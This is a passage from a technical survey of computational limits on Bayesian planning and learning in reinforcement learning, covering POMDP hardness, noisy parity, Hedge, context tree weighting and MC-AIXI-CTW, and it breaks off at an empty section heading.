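Until the robot reaches the dock, it sees the same rooms under every hypothesis. Its policy therefore amounts to a fixed list of doors, which assigns a value to each variable. The robot reaches the dock under exactly those hypotheses whose clauses this assignment satisfies, so its long-run expected reward per step is the fraction of clauses satisfied. If some assignment satisfies them all, the Bayes-optimal value is 1. Otherwise it is at most 1 − 1/m. An algorithm that always found a policy whose value was less than 1/m below the best would solve satisfiability, even though each hypothesis is a deterministic MDP with only n + 2 states and two actions.

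Allowing larger errors doesn't make the problem easy either. Johan Håstad proved that, when every clause has three literals (variables or negated variables), it is NP-hard to distinguish formulas whose clauses can all be true at once from formulas in which barely more than 7/8 of the clauses can. So finding a policy within 0.1 of the best is also NP-hard.

This argument depends on the staircase. If the last room led back to the first instead, the robot could take every left door on one lap and every right door on the next. Every clause contains a plain variable or a negated one, so the robot would reach the dock within two laps and lose at most 2n steps of reward.

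The result also depends on the number of hypotheses growing with the problem. In the deterministic case, the robot learns only which hypotheses the evidence has ruled out. With k hypotheses there are at most 2ᵏ sets of remaining hypotheses, and value iteration over (state, set) pairs finds the exact Bayes-optimal policy. Ten hypotheses multiply the number of states by about a thousand, which is manageable, but a hundred multiply it by about 10³⁰. Kosoy's "small number" of hypotheses has to mean polynomially many, which is still far fewer than any prior rich enough for the real world would contain.

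Some published results sound more hopeful. Brunskill (2012) reports in *Bayes-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Discrete Uncertainty Domains* that the Bayes-optimal policy can be computed efficiently for many problems with a finite set of possible worlds. This is compatible with the worst case being hard. Kolter and Ng give a simple algorithm that comes close to the Bayes-optimal policy after a polynomial number of steps. But its guarantee applies only after those steps, and the robot may have fallen down the stairs by then.

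### When observations reveal enough

POMDP planning becomes much cheaper if every observation says something about the hidden state. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, require that different beliefs about the state lead to noticeably different predictions about the next observation. Let Kp be the distribution of observations when the state has distribution p. A POMDP is γ-observable (this γ is not the discount factor) if, for all distributions p and q over states,

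$$\|Kp-Kq\|_1\ \ge\ \gamma\,\|p-q\|_1$$

where the norm adds up the absolute differences. The robot's unreliable meter has γ = 0.8, the difference between 0.9 and 0.1. A broken meter that reads "high" half the time in both rooms has γ = 0.

If γ is not too small, observations soon correct mistakes in the starting belief. Two robots that start with different beliefs but take the same actions and see the same readings end up with nearly the same beliefs, so a planner can ignore all but the recent history. A near-optimal policy can then be described in quasipolynomial length, whereas an optimal policy for a general POMDP can need exponential space.

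Dobson and colleagues replace this condition with a weaker one. A POMDP is ρ-decodable if some rule for guessing the state from a single observation is right with probability at least ρ, whatever the state. The robot can guess "right room" on a high reading and "left room" on a low one, so ρ is 0.9. Over a long enough stretch of steps, at least one guess is almost certainly right. If the planner knew which one, it could forget everything before it. Since it doesn't, the algorithm keeps the last L observations and actions, together with rounded probabilities for how long ago the state was last revealed, and runs value iteration over these summaries. For S states, A actions, O observations and horizon H, with rewards between 0 and 1, it finds a policy within ε of the best in time at most

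$$\text{poly(input size)}\cdot\Big(\frac{C_1\,A\,O\,S\,H}{\varepsilon}\Big)^{C_2\log(C_3H/\varepsilon)/\rho}$$

with constants C₁, C₂ and C₃. They also prove that a γ-observable POMDP is ρ-decodable with ρ at least a constant times γ², so the same bound covers γ-observable POMDPs with γ² in place of ρ.

"Quasipolynomial" means that the exponent grows only logarithmically. If K is 1,000, then K to the power log₂ K is about 10³⁰, whereas 2 to the power K is about 10³⁰¹. The algorithm is still far from practical. For the two-room robot with 100 steps and an allowed error of 1, the proof uses a window of L = 24 steps, which gives up to 8²⁴, or about 5 × 10²¹, possible windows. A grid over the robot's single probability would do the same job almost instantly. The logarithm probably cannot be removed from the exponent in general. Dobson and colleagues cite a lower bound by Golowich and colleagues,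 who showed that even with constant γ and an error of 0.1, planning in time K^(o(log K)) would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that satisfiability takes exponential time.

Decodability has two practical advantages over γ-observability. A linear program finds the best ρ and its guessing rule in polynomial time, while finding the best γ is NP-hard. Decodability also allows fewer observations than states, which γ-observability rules out. For example, if each observation can come from at most five states, a random guess among them gives ρ = 1/5.

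Neither condition restricts how states change, so a known environment may contain traps. But the conditions don't help with an unknown environment like the corridor, because each room looks the same under all m hypotheses. No rule can therefore guess the true hypothesis with probability above 1/m in every case, and the exponent grows in proportion to m. The bound is also quasipolynomial in the number of states, and a hundred lamps have 2¹⁰⁰ states.

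### Settling for less than the optimum

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) proposes restricting the agent to policies that keep the probability of irreversible steps low. It shows that finding the best such policy is NP-hard in general, and offers an approximation that is safe but may miss good options. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* has a similar idea, which Kosoy calls the expanding safety envelope. The agent starts with actions it knows are safe and uses them to discover other safe actions. It is judged against the best policy built from the actions it could discover this way.

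Kosoy also proposes asking how close a polynomial-time algorithm can get to the Bayes-optimal policy. For many NP-hard optimization problems, researchers have proved or conjectured the best possible approximation ratio, and she hopes for a similar result about Bayesian planning. She fixes a prior over MDPs and, as a point of reference, an arbitrary stationary policy (one that depends only on the current state).

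In the corridor, the choice of reference policy changes what a polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee. If each clause has three literals with different variables, a robot that picks doors at random reaches the dock with probability 7/8. If reward is measured from zero, this robot gets at least 7/8 of the best possible reward, and by Håstad's theorem no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a better ratio unless P = NP. If reward is measured as improvement over random doors, the same theorem implies, again unless P = NP, that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any fixed positive fraction of the best possible improvement.

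Kosoy also asks whether Bayesian planning is harder than NP, which would make good approximation results less likely. It is not harder for deterministic hypotheses and a polynomial horizon, because a policy then produces only one history under each hypothesis, and a list of those histories is a short proof of the policy's value. With random transitions, computing the exact Bayes-optimal value becomes PSPACE-hard, because the corridor can represent any quantified formula, as the game against chance did, if a visible coin flip chooses the door in some of the rooms. This argument does not settle whether approximation is also hard, since the values for true and false formulas may differ by an exponentially small amount.

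## The cost of learning an unknown environment

An agent can fail to learn its environment because its observations carry too little information, in which case a faster computer won't help. It can also fail when the observations carry enough information but extracting it would take an infeasible amount of computation.

### Guessing a password

Kosoy illustrates the lack of information with a guessing game in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. An agent types one bit per step into a terminal and can see what it has typed. After n bits, the terminal unlocks if they match the password, and otherwise it clears the screen for another attempt. An unlocked terminal stays unlocked and gives a reward of 1 per step unless the agent locks it to start again. Every other state gives no reward.

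The game has no traps, and its diameter is only 2n − 1. In the worst case the agent has just typed a wrong first bit, so it needs n − 1 steps to finish the attempt and n more to type the password. The environment also has a short description, made up of some fixed rules and the n-bit password. Yet if the password is random, the agent needs about 2ⁿ⁻¹ attempts on average to find it. For n = 40, that is 550 billion attempts, or 22 trillion steps.

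This rules out a regret bound that would otherwise look natural. Let ℓ be the length of the environment's shortest description, D its diameter and T the number of steps. One might hope for an algorithm whose regret is at most

$$c\,\ell^{\,p}\,D^{\,q}\,T^{\,r}\qquad\text{with constants } c,p,q \text{ and } r<1$$

Kosoy finds the hope reasonable because ℓ measures how much there is to learn. The prior's entropy also measures this, and Russo and Van Roy showed that regret grows with its square root in bandit problems, where the agent repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown rewards. But in 2ⁿ steps of the password game, the agent completes at most 2ⁿ/n attempts, so it finds the password with probability at most 1/n and its expected regret is close to 2ⁿ. When n is large, this is much greater than the hoped-for bound, a power of n times 2^(rn). The prior's entropy is only n bits, but the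 agent learns very little from each attempt. With n = 40, it gains about 10⁻¹² bits from the first failure.

The game is consistent with the bound of Jaksch and colleagues, which depends on the number of states. The game has 2ⁿ states, one for each unfinished string and one for the unlocked terminal. The bound fails if the number of states is replaced with the length of the description, and Kosoy wants a frugal universal prior to have a regret bound of roughly that kind, based on description length.

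She replies by changing what counts as learning. She separates epistemic uncertainty, which an agent should be able to reduce, from aleatoric uncertainty, which is chance. Since nothing but brute force can find a random password, she would treat the password as chance. To make the distinction precise, she borrows a notion from algorithmic statistics. The description of an environment can be split into a program and an input for it, with a total length close to the shortest possible. The description's *sophistication* is the length of the shortest program in any such split. In the password game, a short program contains the rules and the n password bits are its input, so the sophistication stays small however long the password is.

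Kosoy hopes for a regret bound that treats the sophistication and the random remainder separately. She has not proved one, and the password game implies that any such bound must allow exponential growth in the random part. A Bayesian version of the same idea merges all the passwords into a single hypothesis, "the terminal has a random password". The best policy under that hypothesis is to try one password after another, so an agent that does this has no regret. It gets the same reward as before, but is now compared with a policy that doesn't know the password either.

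### A lock without feedback

The password game needs a huge number of states because the agent can see them, but two states per step are enough when they are hidden. Liu, Chung and colleagues describe a combination lock in *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (2022), which they credit to Krishnamurthy and colleagues and to Jin and colleagues. The agent plays episodes of H steps and begins each one in a good state. At every step, one particular action keeps the state good, and any other action makes it bad for the rest of the episode. Both states produce the same observations until the last step, when the agent receives a reward of 1 in the good state and 0 in the bad state.

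The agent can only try sequences of actions. With A actions per step, the number of episodes it needs is exponential in H. Ten actions and twelve choices give 10¹² sequences. So no algorithm can learn every small POMDP from a reasonable amount of data, even if planning required no computation.

### Noisy parity in a hidden Markov model

A hidden Markov model is a POMDP without actions. Its state changes at random, and at each step it emits a symbol that depends on the state. Learning one means finding a model that assigns sequences of symbols nearly the same probabilities as the original does. Mossel and Roch (2006), in *Learning nonsingular phylogenies and hidden Markov models*, point out that four hidden states are enough to encode noisy parity.

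One such model has a hidden state consisting of the latest bit and a running parity, which makes four combinations. At step j the model draws a random bit and emits it. If position j is in the secret subset, the model also adds the bit to the running parity. After n bits, it emits the parity as a label, flipped with some fixed probability. For example, if the secret positions are 1, 3 and 4 and the string is 10110, the running parity after each bit is 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, so the correct label is 1.

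Each sequence from this model is one noisy parity example, so a modest amount of data is enough in principle to learn the model. A learner that models every symbol as a fair coin flip is right about everything except the label. If noise flips the label with probability 0.1, the total variation distance between the learner's model and the true one (the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event) is 0.4. To get much closer, the learner has to solve the noisy parity problem.

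Mossel and Roch trace the difficulty to the model's transition matrices, which have determinant 0 and rank 2. The next state depends on the running parity but not on the latest bit, so two of the four states have identical futures. Their main result for hidden Markov models is a polynomial-time algorithm for learning models where this does not happen. It assumes that the determinant of every matrix, including those that produce the symbols, is at least 1/poly(n) in absolute value, and that each state has probability at least 1/poly(n) at every step. The number of samples and the running time are polynomial in n, in the number of states, and in the inverses of the allowed error and failure probability.

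The determinant condition is nearly the best possible. Perturbing the parity model so that its state stays the same with probability n^(−τ) makes its determinants nonzero, but a learner with far fewer than n^(τ−1) samples cannot distinguish the perturbed model from the original. The condition excludes many models used in practice, because their numbers of states and symbols differ and a non-square matrix has no determinant.

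*Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) mentions that predicting the symbols instead of recovering the model avoids the barrier for models with more hidden states than symbols. In the parity model, a learner that treats every symbol as a coin flip makes an avoidable error on only one symbol in n + 1, so its average error is small. But a small average error doesn't help an agent whose reward depends on that one symbol. Ronca and De Giacomo (2021), in *Efficient PAC Reinforcement Learning in Regular Decision Processes*, construct such an environment, where the agent sees the random bits and then earns 1 for guessing the parity of those in the secret positions.

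### Observations that tell states apart

The combination lock is hard because its observations say nothing about the state. Liu and colleagues therefore require that they always say something. Let K be the matrix that turns probabilities of states into probabilities of observations. A POMDP is α-*weakly revealing* if, at every step,

$$\|Kv\|_2\ \ge\ \alpha\,\|v\|_2\qquad\text{for every vector } v \text{ with one entry per state}$$

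where the norm is the ordinary Euclidean length. For the robot's unreliable dust meter, α is 0.8, and for the lock it is 0. The condition agrees with γ-observability up to factors that depend on the numbers of states and observations.

The algorithm keeps a set of models whose likelihood on the data so far is close to the highest possible. Before each episode, it chooses the model from this set and the policy that together yield the greatest reward, then follows that policy. If the model was right, the reward is high. If it was too optimistic, the new data lower its likelihood relative to other models, and it is eventually removed from the set. For S states, A actions, O observations and episodes of H steps, the regret over k episodes is at most √k times a polynomial in S, A, O, H and 1/α, up to logarithmic factors. Finding a policy within ε of the best takes a polynomial number of episodes,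 proportional to 1/ε².

Some dependence on α is unavoidable. Liu and colleagues prove that in the worst case an agent needs on the order of 1/(αH) episodes, or A^(H−1) if that is smaller. When there are more states than observations, a single observation cannot separate all mixtures of states, so they apply the condition to m consecutive observations. The number of episodes then grows with a power of A^m, and they show that a factor of A^(m−1) is necessary.

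The algorithm is still computationally inefficient, as Liu and colleagues state, because choosing the most optimistic model requires planning for that model. Trying all models on a fine grid takes time exponential in HS²A + HSO. For the two-room robot with 100 steps, this exponent is 1,200 even without its constant factor, and e¹²⁰⁰ is about 10⁵²¹.

*Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) removes the exponential search and assumes γ-observability at every step. As in planning, the agent can then treat its last L actions and observations as if they were the state of an MDP. But it now has to estimate the MDP's transition probabilities from experience, which requires reaching every hidden state without knowing which state it is in.

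The algorithm chooses how to explore from the observations that policies produce. At a given step, it finds a small set of policies whose observation distributions can be combined, with coefficients between −2 and 2, to give the distribution of any other policy. Because observations carry enough information about the hidden states, a random mixture of these policies also visits every state that is reasonably easy to reach. Early estimates may be too poor for this to work, so the algorithm repeats the procedure. Each time the exploration falls short, the next policies reach at least one state at a step where the agent had rarely visited it, so about S × H rounds are enough.

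With failure probability δ and allowed error ε, both the number of samples and the running time are at most

$$(OA)^{CL}\log\frac1\delta,\qquad L=\min\left\{\frac{\log\frac{HSO}{\varepsilon\gamma}}{\gamma^4},\ \frac{\log^2\frac{HSO}{\varepsilon\gamma}}{\gamma^2}\right\}$$

for a constant C > 1. This is quasipolynomial. For the two-room robot with 100 steps and an allowed error of 1, L is about 15, and the bound exceeds a billion even with C set to 1. The known lower bound for planning means that no one can expect polynomial time here. Golowich and colleagues think it plausible that polynomially many samples are enough for a quasipolynomial-time algorithm, but they leave the question open. *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability* (2026) is a more recent attempt to weaken conditions of this type.

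Both algorithms learn from repeated episodes. A robot that falls down the stairs starts the next episode back in the left room, so it loses at most one episode's reward. Without these resets, a trap could reduce an agent's reward for the rest of its life.

### Automata that read the history

Ronca and De Giacomo do obtain polynomial time, under a different restriction. In a *regular decision process*, the next observation and reward may depend on the entire history, but only through the state of a finite automaton that reads it. An agent that knew the automaton could track the automaton's state, and would then face an ordinary MDP. The flat with the unreliable meter is not a regular decision process, because the robot's belief can take infinitely many values.

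In the running example, an agent crosses a grid of two rows and m columns, and an enemy guards each column. The enemy in column i stands in the upper cell with one of two probabilities, and all the enemies switch between their two probabilities whenever the agent runs into an enemy. The agent earns 1 for every enemy it avoids. An automaton with 2m states can represent this environment, since it only has to record the column and which set of probabilities applies.

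Their algorithm takes random actions, restarts from time to time, and infers an automaton from the resulting histories. It then solves the corresponding MDP by value iteration. The number of steps, counting both actions and computation, is polynomial in 1/ε, log(1/δ) and seven quantities. Four of these are the number of actions |A|, the maximum reward R, the number n of automaton states, and 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. The other three are the inverses of:

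- the reachability ρ, the smallest probability with which random actions lead to any given automaton state within n steps;
- the distinguishability μ, which says that for any two automaton states, some continuation has probabilities that differ by at least μ under random actions;
- the degree of determinism η, the smallest nonzero probability of any observation.

If the agent knows an upper bound n̂ on the number of automaton states, the expected number of actions is, up to logarithmic factors, at most

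$$\frac{|A|\,\hat n\,|\Sigma|}{\rho\,\eta}\left(\frac1{\mu^2}+\frac{\hat n^2|\Sigma|^2|A|^2R^2}{(1-\gamma)^6\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

where |Σ| is the number of possible combinations of action, observation and reward. Without such an upper bound, the guarantee worsens to a polynomial that includes ε^(−10) and (1 − γ)^(−30). Even the better formula gives very large numbers. For ten columns, enemy probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, γ = 0.9 and an allowed error of 1, it comes to about 10¹⁷ actions. It is an upper bound, and the algorithm may need far fewer.

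Ronca and De Giacomo also prove that, if noisy parity is hard, no algorithm can do without any of these seven quantities. The two obstacles to learning correspond to different quantities. A version of the password game that hides the agent's progress needs only a small automaton, but random actions open the terminal with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so 1/ρ is exponential. In the noisy parity environment, random actions reach every state easily. But early on, the running parity affects only complete continuations, each of which is exponentially unlikely, so 1/μ is exponential.

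Kosoy had proposed the same class of environments under the name "unifilar MDPs" before she learned of this work. She considers the assumption that random actions reach every state "clearly insufficiently general" but an interesting starting point. A general agent would need to reach states that random actions practically never reach, such as having written a working program.

### Exploring without labels

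In practice, neural networks often succeed at prediction tasks that theory classes as hard, but *Exploration is Harder than Prediction* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2024) gives evidence that good prediction alone would not be enough to solve the rest of an agent's learning problem.

In a block MDP, a small hidden MDP produces rich observations such as images. Each observation determines the hidden state, but the agent does not know the decoding function, only a class Φ that contains it. The number of episodes the agent needs is polynomial in log|Φ| and the size of the hidden MDP. However, the known general algorithms take time polynomial in |Φ|, which is exponential in n for networks of n neurons. Learning to act in a block MDP is at least as hard as the related regression problem, in which the learner sees observations with labels that depend on the hidden state and must predict the labels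 of new observations. Golowich and colleagues ask whether learning to act is harder than regression.

A two-step example illustrates the main idea. The hidden state b is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the agent's action a, also 0 or 1, changes it to b + a (modulo 2). The agent must reach state 0 with high probability, so it has to work out b from its first observation. That observation contains a random string and one extra bit. The extra bit is the parity of the string on a secret subset of its positions, plus b (modulo 2), and noise flips the result with probability ½ − δ. The observation also contains an encrypted copy of b that is useless without the secret.

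If a learner's observations were labelled with the true b, subtracting the label would leave an ordinary noisy parity example, which for δ = 0.01 is correct 51 per cent of the time. The agent has no labels, so it can only combine the two observations of an episode, whose states differ by the agent's action. Adding the two observations and the action cancels b but combines the noise from both observations, so the resulting example is correct only 50.02 per cent of the time. In general, the advantage over guessing falls from δ to 2δ².

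The agent thus needs about 2,500 times as many examples, which alone would be tolerable, but the increase in computing time is worse. Golowich and colleagues assume that, for labels this noisy, the time to learn parities grows faster than any fixed power of 1/δ. Going from δ to δ² can then multiply the computing time by more than any such power. In the example, random actions already reach state 0 half the time, which would satisfy the usual definition of exploration. The full proof therefore uses longer episodes in which random actions explore badly. It shows that for every constant C there is a family of block MDPs in which finding policies that reach all the states takes at least (HAS log|Φ|)^C times as long as regression. The comparison covers only regression on data that some policy in the family could produce.

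Another theorem shows that, if strong pseudorandom permutations exist, a reward-seeking agent needs exponential time in some block MDPs, even when it can call a nearly perfect regression routine whose running time is not counted. The result does not hold if the routine is exponentially accurate. In these environments, every fixed sequence of actions leads to the same distribution of hidden states, so the agent cannot make informative labels for the routine by comparing action sequences.

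Regression is enough in special cases, such as when the agent learns from a fixed dataset that already covers all the relevant states, or when the environment lasts a single step. It is also enough in a block MDP with deterministic hidden transitions, because fixed sequences of actions can then explore it, and the agent can use regression to discard sequences that reach no new states. The separation depends on an assumption about extremely noisy parities and on environments constructed for the proof, so it does not show that ordinary tasks have this difficulty. It does mean that an environment can be too hard for an agent to explore even when the hypothesis class is easy to fit to labelled data.

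## Averaging over very many hypotheses

A learner that only has to predict does not need to explore, but it still has to combine the forecasts of all its hypotheses. The amount of data it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses, while the obvious method of combining them takes time proportional to the number itself.

### Bayes' rule with three hypotheses

Suppose the robot is parked in the right room and doesn't know what condition its dust meter is in. In that room a working meter reads "high" with probability 0.9, a broken one with probability 0.5, and one wired backwards with probability 0.1. The robot gives each hypothesis a weight of one third.

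A Bayesian mixture predicts with the weighted average of the hypotheses' probabilities, so the robot at first expects "high" with probability 0.5. After each reading, it multiplies every weight by the probability its hypothesis assigned to that reading, then rescales the weights to add to 1. One "high" reading changes them to 0.60, 0.33 and 0.07, and the next prediction is 0.71. Another "high" changes them to 0.76, 0.23 and 0.01, and the prediction rises to 0.80.

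A mixture of N equally weighted hypotheses gives any data at least 1/N times the probability that the best hypothesis gives it. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) uses this to show that if one of the hypotheses is true, the squared errors in the mixture's predicted probabilities add up to at most ln N in expectation, however long the learner runs. For 2¹⁰⁰ hypotheses, ln N is only about 69, but each update takes time proportional to N.

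### Hedge

The bound on squared errors is useful only if some hypothesis is true or nearly true. The Hedge algorithm of Freund and Schapire, also known as exponential or multiplicative weights, needs no such assumption. Its hypotheses are "experts", each of which suffers a loss between 0 and 1 in every round, and an adversary may choose the losses. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Give every expert a weight of 1.
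2. In each round, pick an expert at random with probability proportional to its weight, and follow its advice.
3. Once the losses are known, multiply the weight of each expert i by e^(−ηℓ(i)), where ℓ(i) is its loss and η is a fixed learning rate. Go back to 2.

Suppose three experts forecast each day which room will get dirtier, and a wrong forecast has a loss of 1. If η = ln 2, each mistake halves the weight of the expert who made it.

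| Day | Weights of A, B, C | Probabilities | Losses | Hedge's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0, 1, 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1, ½, ½ | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 1, 0, 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | ½, ½, ¼ | 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.40 |

Expert A has the lowest total loss, 1, and Hedge's expected loss is 1.82, so Hedge's regret is 0.82. Bayes' rule is the special case of Hedge in which η is 1 and an expert's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the outcome, except that such losses can exceed 1.

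The regret bound comes from following the total weight W. Hazan and Koren (2015), in *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, give a version of the argument. W starts at N. If Hedge's expected loss in a round is m, then because e^(−z) ≤ 1 − z + z² for z ≥ 0, that round multiplies W by at most

$$1-\eta m+\eta^2\ \le\ e^{-\eta m+\eta^2}$$

After T rounds with total expected loss M, W is therefore at most N·e^(−ηM+η²T). But W is also at least the weight of the best expert, which is e^(−ηL) if its total loss is L. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

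$$M-L\ \le\ \frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\eta T\ =\ 2\sqrt{T\ln N}\qquad\text{for }\eta=\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{T}}$$

Squaring the number of experts raises this bound by only about 41 per cent.

The experts could instead be all the rules that predict the next reading of the dust meter from the last ten. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible windows of ten readings, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 10³⁰⁸, rules. The bound guarantees an average regret of at most 0.1 after 284,000 readings, which take just over three days at one reading a second. But Hedge would have to update about 10³⁰⁸ weights every second. For windows of n readings, the number of rules is doubly exponential in n, at 2 to the power 2ⁿ, while the number of readings needed grows only in proportion to 2ⁿ.

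In this particular class, a rule's weight is a product of 1,024 factors, one for each window, and each factor depends only on what the rule predicts after that window. When Hedge divides the weight of all rules that predict "high" now by the total weight, the factors for the other 1,023 windows cancel out. The robot can therefore keep two weights for each window and make exactly the same predictions with 2,048 numbers.

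### Context tree weighting

The table of windows treats every window as a separate problem, even if only the last reading matters. Context tree weighting, which Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens published in 1995, also averages over how much of the past matters. Its hypotheses are binary trees. The most recent bit selects a branch at the root, the bit before it selects the next branch, and so on down to a leaf, which holds a probability for the next bit. Branches can differ in length, so the same tree may use ten past bits in some cases and only one in others. There are five such trees of depth at most 2, 26 of depth at most 3, and about 10¹⁸¹ of depth at most 10.

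The algorithm keeps one full tree of depth D and counts, at each node, how many zeros and ones have followed that node's context. After a zeros and b ones, the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimate of the probability that the next bit is 1 is (b + ½)/(a + b + 1). Multiplying these estimates as the bits arrive gives a probability P_KT for all the bits seen at the node. The algorithm then works from the leaves to the root. At a leaf, the weighted probability P_w equals P_KT. At any other node s, with children s0 and s1,

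$$P_w(s)=\tfrac12\,P_{KT}(s)+\tfrac12\,P_w(s0)\,P_w(s1)$$

The first half covers trees that stop at s, and the second half covers trees that look one bit further back. Suppose D = 2 and the data are 10101010, with the first two bits used only as context.

| Context | Bits that followed | P_KT | P_w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last two bits 10 | 1, 1, 1 | 5/16 | 5/16 |
| Last two bits 01 | 0, 0, 0 | 5/16 | 5/16 |
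| Last two bits 00 or 11 | none | 1 | 1 |
| Last bit 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 5/16 | 5/16 |
| Last bit 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 5/16 | 5/16 |
| Root (no context) | 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 5/1024 | 105/2048 |

If the next bit is 1, the root value becomes 90/2048. Dividing this by 105/2048 gives a predicted probability of 6/7 that the next bit is 1.

A direct average over the five trees also gives 105/2048. The tree that ignores the past has prior weight ½ and gives the six bits probability 5/1024. The other four have weight ⅛ each and all give probability 25/256, because looking back a second bit doesn't divide the data any further here. *Bayesian Context Trees* (2020) proves for alphabets of any size that the value at the root exactly equals this average, which it calls the predictive likelihood under the prior.

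The recursion works because of the distributive law. Every tree that splits on the last bit has one subtree for contexts ending in 0 and another for contexts ending in 1, and the two subtrees predict different bits of the data. The sum over all pairs of subtrees is therefore the product of two separate sums. A new bit changes only the D + 1 nodes on one path from the root to a leaf. With D = 10, the algorithm updates 11 nodes to average over 10¹⁸¹ trees.

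The prior applies a form of Occam's razor by halving a tree's weight for each node shallower than the maximum depth. Averaging also requires little extra data. By a bound of Willems and colleagues, the total log loss of context tree weighting over 10,000 symbols is at most about 34 bits higher than that of a predictor given a four-leaf tree and its probabilities in advance.

### An approximation to AIXI

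Veness and colleagues used these trees to build MC-AIXI-CTW, an agent that approximates AIXI. Unlike AIXItl, it doesn't run programs one by one. The agent writes each observation and reward in binary and keeps a separate context tree for each bit position. It uses actions as context but doesn't predict them. It plans with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures from this mixture and takes more samples for actions that have done well so far.

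They tested it on eight small problems, including mazes, noughts and crosses, a three-card form of poker, and the tiger problem, in which the agent must open one of two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a pot of gold. It can listen first, for a penalty of 1, and hears the correct door 85 per cent of the time. The agent began each problem knowing nothing of the rules. It matched or beat two earlier learning agents and came close to optimal play, but sometimes needed a lot of experience. A small maze took 2,500 steps, noughts and crosses 500,000, and the poker game 5 million.

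A harder test was a version of Pacman with about 10⁶⁰ states. The agent observes only nearby walls, food and ghosts in its line of sight, and a rough signal for the smell of food. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase ghosts after eating a power pill.

The agent has no guarantee in environments with traps, because the argument for its long-run performance assumes that it can recover from every mistake. It also lacks the computing power to plan far enough ahead to judge the value of new information, so Veness and colleagues made it sometimes take random actions. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) reports that AIQI-CTW, another agent based on context tree weighting, did better than MC-AIXI-CTW in all the paper's experiments with limited computation.

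The context-tree prior is simple and takes little compute to average over, but it isn't rich enough to serve as a frugal universal prior. Veness and colleagues call it unrealistic to expect their agent to cope with real images or audio. Even if each bit is just the parity of the previous 20, a rule that a very short program can describe, the tree needs about a million leaves, and the learner has to learn the prediction at each one separately.

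### Networks in which averaging is hard

A Bayesian network describes a joint distribution over many variables by letting each depend directly on only a few others. For example, describing a hundred lamps that each depend on two others takes only a few hundred numbers. But predicting one lamp's state requires averaging over the states of all the other unobserved lamps. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that doing this exactly is NP-hard.

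A network can encode the satisfiability problem. It has a fair coin for each of the n variables in a formula, a node for each clause, and a chain of nodes that checks whether all the clauses are true. The probability that the last node is true equals the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2ⁿ. Computing this probability exactly therefore reveals whether the formula has a satisfying assignment.

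Simulating the network many times would estimate that probability to within 0.01, which is not accurate enough to tell 2⁻ⁿ from zero. But Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that even rough estimates are hard once the learner has to condition on an observation. We can see why by adding one more coin and an alarm to the network. If the added coin lands heads, the alarm rings when the formula is true. If it lands tails, the alarm rings when 2n further coins all land heads. Given that the alarm has rung, the probability that the added coin landed heads is zero if no assignment satisfies the formula, and at least 1 − 2⁻ⁿ if one does. An estimate within 0.4 of the right answer is therefore enough to tell whether the formula can be satisfied.

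A recursion much like context tree weighting computes the average exactly in polynomial time when the graph of direct dependencies is a tree and each variable has few values. So building hypotheses from small parts makes averaging feasible only if the parts also connect in a suitable way.

### Calling an optimization routine

A learner might avoid averaging if it has a fast routine for finding the hypothesis that best fits a set of data. Theorists call such a routine an optimization oracle and count each call to it as one step. The oracle is enough when the data are independent random examples because, as Hazan and Koren recall, the hypothesis that best fits a number of examples proportional to log N will also predict new examples well.

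Following the best expert so far can fail badly against an adversary. Suppose expert A loses ½ in the first round and expert B loses nothing. In every later round, the current leader loses 1 and the other expert loses nothing. The lead then changes after every round, so over T rounds a learner that follows the leader loses almost T, while each expert loses only about T/2.

Kalai and Vempala (2005) solve this by following the *perturbed* leader. The learner adds random noise to each expert's total and picks the leader on the altered totals, so an adversary can no longer predict when the lead will change. The regret is of order √(T log N), as for Hedge. But the method generally needs a separate random number for every expert, as Dudík, Haghtalab and colleagues point out in *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning and Auction Design* (2016).

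When losses are linear, a learner can avoid handling each hypothesis separately. A courier crossing a grid of 20 by 20 blocks has about 138 billion shortest routes, but only 840 street segments. A route's delay is the sum of the delays on its segments, so the courier can add one random number to each segment's delay and run an ordinary shortest-path algorithm. *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (2026) uses similar structure. Its rewards are linear up to a constant, and calls to a best-fit routine give regret of order T^(3/4).

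Dudík and colleagues extend the method to nonlinear losses by adding invented data to the history. Their version requires a small set of m possible situations such that any two hypotheses earn different rewards in at least one of them. The learner gives each situation a random weight, adds the weighted situations to the real history and asks the oracle for the best fit. If unequal rewards always differ by at least δ, the regret is of order m√T/δ, with one oracle call per round and running time polynomial in m and T.

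The noisy parity problem meets this requirement. Its hypotheses are the 2ⁿ subsets of n positions, and any two subsets can be distinguished using n test strings, each with a single one in a different position. With an oracle, a learner could therefore compete with the best subset in polynomial time. But the oracle would have to solve noisy parity, so the method leaves the hard computation to the oracle, whose running time isn't counted.

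*Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) describes similar reductions for agents that act in contextual bandit problems, where a decision doesn't affect later situations. The reductions call one routine to predict rewards and another to find the best action.

### What an oracle cannot do

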